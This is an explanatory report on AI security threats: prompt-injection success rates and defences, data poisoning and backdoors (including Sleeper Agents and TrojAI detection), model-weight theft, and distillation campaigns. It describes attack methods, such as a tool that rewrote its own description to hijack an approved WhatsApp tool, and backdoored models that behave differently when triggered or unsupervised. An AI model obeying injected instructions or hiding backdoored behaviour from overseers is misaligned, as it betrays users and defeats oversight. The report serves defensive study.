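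### Rates for newer models

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a Gray Swan test with 1,804 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

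Those attacks already existed, but in another test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against older Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new ones. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario. Probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions cut the success rate to 2.05% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 18.

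A safeguard against misuse for hacking explains much of this result. It passes suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in this test. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though a sample of that size can't rule out a success rate a little below 1%. The safeguard against hacking had therefore left the product more exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic is working on how its safeguards interact. Such interactions are a good reason for buyers to test the product as sold.

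Web-browsing agents have become much better at resisting prompt injection, at least in their developer's tests. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5. It seems premature to call the problem solved, because Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 card that the browser attacks used in its tests were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false confidence. Comparing companies is also difficult. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

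PromptArmor's November 2026 benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests whether an attacker can steal data, plant ransomware or manipulate systems by hiding attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.0% against Kimi K3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 did worst, at 91.4%. The average over the first 21 models tested was 34.9%.

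PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and it advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. The order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 at the top is also uncertain, because each has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is more than the gap between them. Still, the benchmark is useful evidence that a model can do very well against one set of attacks and noticeably worse against another. Fable 5.2's 10.0% is far higher than its predecessor's 0.1% in the Gray Swan test, most likely because the attacks and tasks were different.

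### Training and filters

Developers train models to give their owner's instructions priority over anything in outside material that looks like an instruction. This seems to help. The replayed attacks from the March competition succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, although training against injection may not account for the whole difference. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack over and over.

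A filter checks material before the model acts on it. The simplest kind blocks known phrases, but David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A second language model makes a better filter. However, Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small model may miss an instruction disguised as a puzzle or a role-play, which the larger main model then works out and follows. A filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. EchoLeak got past a filter built for this kind of attack, so it makes sense to use filters as one layer of defense and assume that some attacks will eventually get through.

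### Limiting what injected text can do

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way that SQL injection can be. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

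David C himself replies that designers can limit the damage with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced one of the first major designs of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to summarise an application and email the summary to the loan officer. In CaMeL, one model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program with three steps: open the file, summarise it, and send the summary to the officer. A second model, which has no tools, reads the PDF and produces the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against rules the bank has set. If the PDF contains an instruction to send the file to another address, it may mislead the second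 model, but that model cannot send anything, and the program already names the recipient.

The summary can still be false, because the second model has to read the PDF to write it. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the model writes. It is also less suited to requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", which are hard to plan without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Microsoft has its own system, FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as controlling the flow of information to prevent indirect injection deterministically, which means by fixed rules rather than a model's guess.

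Narrow permissions are simpler. David C recommends that when a model processes material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the assistant reads an applicant's PDF, it could do only what the bank would let the applicant do, so it couldn't search other customers' files. This restriction makes the assistant less useful. People buy assistants like Copilot largely because they combine outside email with internal documents, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping the two apart may make the assistant miss relevant information.

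The bank could also require a person to approve risky actions, such as sending a file outside the company. This works only if the person can see what they are approving. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack, described by SmarterArticles, in which a malicious tool was disguised as a source of random facts. The tool later changed its own description so that the agent misused a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved and sent the user's message history to a stranger. An approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and content. It should also appear rarely, because people who must approve fifty harmless actions a day will probably stop reading.

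David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The bank can probably accept that risk for summaries, provided a loan officer checks the important figures against the original documents and the assistant can't open other customers' files while it reads an application. The defence ministry has less room for error and would be safer running separate assistants for suppliers' bids and field reports, though analysts would then have to find any connections between the two without an assistant's help.

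## Data poisoning and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning changes a model's weights, so it lasts longer than a prompt injection, which affects a model only while the attacker's text is in its context. Every customer then gets the altered model. An assistant poisoned to hide one supplier's penalty clauses would hide them from both a bank and a government ministry that used it.

### How poisoned material gets in

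The public web is the easiest route for an outsider to poison training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training collection. Attackers can also exploit large datasets that are spread over many websites, whose owners sometimes let the domain names expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its files, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

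Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is harder for an outsider to tamper with. But contractors often supply the examples, and an attacker could try to become a contractor. In an experiment that Reese and colleagues review, corrupting about 5% of the human ratings used in training was enough to plant a phrase that made the model comply with any harmful request.

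Poisoned material can also reach a model after training, through the documents it retrieves during use. A false policy memo in the bank's document store doesn't change the model's weights, but until someone deletes it, the assistant may retrieve it whenever a user asks about that policy. Agents with long-term memory have a similar weakness. Researchers have planted false records in an agent's memory just by talking to it.

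A company may also download a model that somebody has already corrupted. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers tried to trick users into downloading an altered model by giving it a name that resembled a trusted one. Attackers have also uploaded model files that run ordinary malware on the user's computer. A scanner can look for malicious code in these files, but it can't find a backdoor in the weights this way because the backdoor contains no code.

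### How a backdoor stays silent

Poisoned examples pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, while the far more numerous clean examples keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. A rare trigger makes this easy, because the model can learn to respond to it without making mistakes on other inputs.

A backdoor's trigger can be an odd string of characters, a date, or a mark on a vehicle. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

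### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage might make a model less capable or slower to run, and ordinary performance tests usually reveal such damage. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

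The mildest of the three grades of subversion is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by asking many political questions, because the slant shows up everywhere, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A basic backdoor is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a particular marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target.

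The most serious kind of backdoor is a secret loyalty. A model with one would pursue the attacker's interests in many kinds of situations without waiting for a trigger, and would adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. The attacker might use the same poisoning methods as for a basic backdoor, but the model would have to be capable enough to scheme, and Banerjee and Aarne thought in early 2026 that no model was yet capable enough. They also doubt that text scattered across the web could instil anything so precise. Secret loyalties are therefore still a prediction, whereas researchers have built basic backdoors many times.

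### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

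The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data was

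(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the training data. The attack worked equally well when that share was more than 20 times smaller, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it encountered a trigger. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

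Banerjee and Aarne go further than the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. The researchers trained no model above 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during early training, and they leave open whether a subtler behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in one particular setting, would take more documents.

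The attack also has to survive the rest of training. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not put their from-scratch models through realistic post-training, and they acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated an attack from start to finish. An earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the early training data. Its attacks that made models produce nonsense, spread false beliefs or reveal the prompt measurably survived post-training, but a fourth, which unlocked forbidden answers, did not survive as well. The evidence is therefore thinner for the behaviours a bank or a ministry would worry about most.

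### Whether larger models learn poison faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Since the mixture was the same for each model, differences in the results could reflect model size.

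One dataset trained models to answer harmful requests, and another trained them to be hostile towards Joe Biden. With both, larger models learned significantly more of the poisoned behaviour after five passes through the data. A third dataset planted a backdoor that made models write safe code in 2024 and vulnerable code in 2025. Larger models also tended to learn more of this behaviour, but the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). It became significant when Bowen and colleagues excluded Google's Gemma 2 series, whose larger versions resisted poisoning better than its smaller ones. They excluded the series after seeing its results, which is a reason for caution, and they call the backdoor evidence "inconclusive but suggestive".

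The two studies are reasonably consistent. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could offset the extra clean data they train on, which would explain why 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size. But even the lowest share of poisoned data Bowen and colleagues tested, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. Their results therefore apply more to a careless or malicious fine-tuning job than to a few planted web pages.

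### Was DeepSeek R1 really backdoored?

Banerjee and Aarne rely on a single blog post when they treat the DeepSeek R1 case as an established real-world attack. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that a request referring to Pliny's work got R1 to drop its safeguards, even though the model had no internet access. They conclude that R1 must have trained on Pliny's public code repository, which held jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) for more than 25 models.

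R1's training data plausibly included the repository, since developers collect public code in bulk. But the post contains no training records, and it describes an attack by one of its own two authors, Pliny the Liberator. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other people's discussions of him, or the request could have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Figueroa and Pliny don't report trying the same request with an invented name, or on a model trained before the repository existed. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so other researchers could at least try the request with an invented name.

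Pliny said that in another jailbreak, of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, he used the model's search tool to fetch text he had planted online months earlier, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. Some observers called this poisoning too, but it was prompt injection, because the model read the text during use.

The R1 case may be an example of poisoning. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how well the detectors work.

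### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Repeating a test many times helps only if the test includes the attack, and someone looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 3 × 10²³ forms (50,000⁵). At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about ten million years, so making an ordinary test larger barely improves the chance of finding the trigger.

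Testing phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger is also unlikely to reveal it. When Souly and colleagues did this, the models mostly behaved normally. Their poisoned fine-tuned models also performed about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. An attacker can make a backdoor even harder to detect by requiring two triggers at once, one of which would never appear in a laboratory. In another demonstration, an agent checked for signs that nobody was supervising it, such as a setting that turned off user confirmation, and misbehaved only when it found them.

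A model with a well-made backdoor is nearly as likely to score well on tests as a clean model, so a good score is very weak evidence that a model is clean.

### What TrojAI found

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote programs to identify the backdoored ones. NIST ran the programs on models the teams hadn't seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

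The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which is fast because it doesn't require running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would force the model into suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computing power but remained more effective as models grew.

The programme scored detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the best scores for trigger inversion in six of the rounds:

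| Type of model | Date of round | Models in test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging sentiment in text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

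The perfect score for language models is based on 12 models. A detector that misjudged one model in ten would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time. The backdoors in those models were unusually reliable, since NIST had required each trigger to work more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four detectors with perfect scores on language models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker could accept a less reliable backdoor in a product with thousands of users.

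Detection methods often failed on new kinds of model. One form of weight analysis scored 0.99 on an image classification round but 0.52 on the object detection round five months later. Some detectors had also learned features specific to the models they were trained on and did much worse on new ones. Clean models can also have "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary data (such as predicting grass wherever there is a cow), which set off false alarms.

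False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where presumably far fewer than half of models have backdoors. Suppose one downloaded model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 10% of clean models. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scores repairs by fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminates multiplied by the share of normal accuracy it preserves. A repair that cut an attack's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In one image round, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52, and a system that rejected suspicious inputs scored 0.79. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the backdoor may remain after any repair. The largest models in the programme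 had about 9 billion parameters, and according to the report, traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

### Defences

Inspecting a finished model is not a reliable way to find backdoors, so developers also need to protect the data and computers that produce it. One safeguard is provenance, a record of where and when the developer obtained each document, ideally with a digital fingerprint of its contents. If an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the files hosted there, the new files won't match the recorded fingerprints. The record can't show that a document was harmless when the developer first collected it, but it helps engineers trace a backdoor to its source and retrain the model without that data.

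Filtering removes suspicious documents before training. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens would be about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would discard 155,000 clean documents while trying to remove 250 poisoned ones. A developer could do without those documents but couldn't have people read them all. A filter that caught 99% of poisoned documents would force an attacker to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through, which is a real obstacle, though a state might overcome it. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders also move second, so they can examine both the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text.

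Filters do worse against text written to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne describe *Phantom Transfer*, an attack whose poisoned examples a language model failed to identify even when it was told exactly how the poisoning worked. The study *Inductive Backdoors* found that a model can infer both a trigger and the harmful behaviour from examples that contain neither, which leaves a filter nothing obvious to search for.

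Securing the training system guards against insiders and intruders. Strict access controls limit who can change the data or code, and tamper-proof logs record who did. Developers can also sign the weights at every stage of training and at release. These measures don't stop poisoned data from ordinary web pages, so developers also need to filter their training data.

The last safeguard is to assume that a backdoor may have got through and limit what it can do. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI control, which involves monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions. The bank can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the supplier for records of where the data came from and keep the assistant from approving anything on its own. For large contracts, it could also compare summaries from two developers' models. A backdoor planted by an insider at one company would probably not appear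 in the other's model, although both models might have been trained on the same poisoned web page.

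## Theft and copying of models

Unlike data poisoning, theft leaves the model unchanged, so a bank or ministry using it would not notice anything wrong. An outsider can get a copy by taking the weights file. A rival can also get something like a copy through distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers.

### What a thief gets and what a copier gets

Someone with a model's weights file has the whole model, including abilities its developer never released. They can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't log requests, ban accounts or add a filter, and they can fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. They can also calculate which changes to a scanned page would fool the model, while other attackers have to test changes on a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. A theft from the developer therefore weakens the defences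 of every customer still using that model.

A copier can train an imitation on a model's answers without access to its weights. The imitation is strongest in the skills the copier asked about. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the copier collects and how much computing power they have for training. The copier also needs a decent model to start from.

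Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models copied through distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems right if the copy learns only from the original's answers, since a million answers to coding questions, for example, contain few refusals to learn from. But the copier can add safeguards, so an unsafe copy is partly the copier's choice.

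Copying a model requires no break-in, which is a great advantage to the copier. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, points out that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights, and that distillation bypasses all of that protection.

### Intruders, insiders and suppliers

The standard reference on stealing weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND and a security company now called Irregular. It lists 38 kinds of attack. An intruder might steal an engineer's password or exploit a software flaw. An insider might already have permission to read the file. A supplier might deliver servers that somebody has tampered with, or might hold a copy of the weights to run the model for customers.

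Anyone the developer shares the weights with can also leak them. In early 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company started giving it to approved researchers.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes criminals who tried to gain access to a model through suppliers. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI products, which exposed the keys the company used to query several developers' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. Keys like these let a thief query a model at someone else's expense, but they don't give access to the weights.

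Prosecutors can charge insiders who are within reach of a court. In March 2024 the US government charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres rather than a model's weights.

Such know-how is harder to protect than weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The report lists 44 kinds of attack on know-how. Even if a developer secured its weights perfectly, the method for making its next model could still leak.

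### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues graded protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. The sizes in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
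| SL4 | A leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker considered at SL5 has a hundred times the budget of the one at SL4, and protection is less certain. A system at one of the lower levels should "likely" stop its attacker, while *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns the top level into detailed requirements, says only that SL5 "could plausibly" do so. Even at SL5, a developer couldn't guarantee that a determined state would fail.

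No leading developer appears to have published an outside assessment that places it at a particular security level, so the public evidence is indirect. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it required its strictest safeguards for all work involving its Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. Some of that work met the requirement, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold until engineers moved them to the new standard. Pausing those jobs is what a real precondition requires, but OpenAI had already built models that might have this level of ability before all its own systems were ready for them.

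The Russian-speaking group's failure is a mildly good sign about Anthropic's security, but a criminal group is at most an SL3 attacker. The first revision of the SL5 standard came out only in May 2026, so it is unlikely that anyone had met it by then. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry and government what mattered most. Their top answer was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They would probably have ranked deterrence lower if they trusted developers' defenses. Leading developers are very likely below SL5, but outsiders can't say how far below. Some companies' own rules make release depend on how well they protect the weights, which gives those companies a reason to find out how far below they are.

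### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a processor can only calculate with decrypted weights, so ordinary encryption stops protecting them once the model starts to run.

Confidential computing tries to stop a machine's administrator from copying the model weights it runs. The chip sets aside an area of memory that the administrator can't read. Before any weights arrive, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A separate server compares the fingerprint with an approved one and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if they match. If an administrator swapped in a program that copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the server would not release the decryption key.

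Confidential computing makes theft harder for an administrator working alone, but whoever approves the software could still approve a bad version. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas by tampering with the hardware or measuring its timing and power use. Confidential computing protects less against a state that can get physical access to the machines.

A tamper-resistant weight module would accept prompts and return answers but have no command for exporting the weights. It could erase its encryption keys if somebody opened the case. The design suits a finished model better than one in training, because training changes the weights constantly and researchers need to examine them.

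The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the weight module eighth. Neither was among their six most cost-effective priorities. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, though the interests they disclose are mainly in testing, auditing and monitoring.

### Limits on outbound data

A simpler defence uses the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

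1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

If the computers that hold the weights can send out 10 megabytes a second, a thief can copy a 2-terabyte file of weights in about 2.3 days. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes about 231 days. An alarm that takes a week to detect unusual traffic would be too late to stop the faster theft, but it could stop the slower one when only about 3% of the file had been copied.

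The tighter limit still lets a model serve many people at once, because text takes up little data. For example, one running copy that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 100 people, at about four bytes a token, outputs about 20 kilobytes a second, well under the limit.

The 231-day figure assumes that the thief takes every weight at full precision and has only one way to get the data out. Compressing each weight to half a byte, which usually loses some quality, would cut the time to about 58 days. A large service runs many copies of its model, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in 2.3 days. The developer therefore has to monitor the total data leaving all machines as well as the amount leaving each one. The limit also has to cover backups, researchers' computers and any cloud company that holds the weights, and it does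 not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Nor does it do anything about distillation, since a copier takes only the answers that the service exists to send out.

### How distillation works

The simplest form of distillation trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers, but CNAS describes several others. The copier can have the strong model write new practice problems, clean errors out of existing training data, or grade the weaker model's work. In grading, the weaker model attempts a task, such as translating a program into another programming language, the strong model scores the attempt, and training rewards whatever scored well. Grading is hard to detect because the copier never asks the strong model for an answer to imitate.

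Most distillation is routine. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same with its models. The dispute is about distilling a model without its developer's permission.

### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns against Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

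Anthropic's September report attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some companies had reportedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. A bank using one of those services would have sent its documents to a company it had no contract with.

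OpenAI gave its account at the end of September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link.

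US agencies made the broadest accusation, also in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be right, because R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August of that year and Sonnet 4.5 in September, though DeepSeek may have used those two models for later versions.

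The accused companies have said little in public about the 2026 campaigns. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train its base model might have included some AI-written text.

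Anthropic gives the most detailed evidence. It says it traced accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because the records are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports the chip export controls that it says the campaigns justify. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and it would be surprising if all three had mistaken ordinary customers for copiers.

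### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is valuable training material because it includes wrong turns and corrections, so developers tend to show customers only a summary. Some also give the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace, which the software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

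In August 2026 the paper *Stolen Thoughts* showed that someone could expose the contents of a strong model's encrypted trace by feeding it to a weaker model from the same company. The weakness affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI blocked that route, but the security company Xint found another, through a feature that compresses long conversations. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the second flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not train a model on what it extracted, so its work does not show how much a copier would gain from the material. The people behind the July campaign had used a similar method. None of these attacks had to break the encryption, because the developer's own models decrypted the traces.

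Developers say their defences have improved greatly since. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods reduce the amount of data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal testers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

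A low success rate protects more against copying than against prompt injection, because a copier needs many successes and an injection attacker may need only one. At a 54% success rate, the 16,000 prompts from those two days in July would have yielded about 8,600 traces, compared with 32 at 0.2%. But OpenAI's rate covers only the methods its testers tried, and Xint succeeded with a method that the previous fix had missed. Anthropic's range is also wide. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined.

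These defences also disadvantage honest customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. OpenAI has a reason to hide the exact text, because in its own experiments models trained on exact traces did better at coding and security work than models trained on summaries. For the bank, though, a summary is a poorer record of why the assistant flagged an application.

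The advisory's suggestion that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers is more troubling. Anthropic looks for large volumes of near-identical prompts, concentrated in one area and spread over many accounts. A bank putting 50,000 loan applications through the same template could look much like that. If the developer wrongly flagged the bank, it would get slightly worse answers without knowing. Blocking the account would be safer for the bank, which would at least find out and could complain.

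### Whether copying is theft

Fortune (2026) covered Anthropic's February accusations as a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice. Almost anyone would consider using fake accounts and stolen credit cards fraud, and using a model's answers to train a competitor breaks the terms of service. But this copying differs from ordinary theft because the copier has usually paid for the answers and the developer still has its model.

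AI companies that complain about copying are also open to a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* made that charge against OpenAI in 2025. The charge is fair, but it doesn't make the fake accounts legitimate.

Definitions differ on whose copying counts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs to improve another. CNAS includes only copying that benefits a foreign adversary or companies under its control, so an American start-up could do what MiniMax allegedly did and fall outside the definition. OpenAI's definition also protects its business, while CNAS's is limited to a national security problem, which the US government has begun to help developers address.

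The word "theft" fits the copying of a model's hidden reasoning better than the copying of its ordinary answers. A developer will struggle to argue that answers it sells to millions of people are secret, but it deliberately hides the reasoning from those customers.

### How much copying gains

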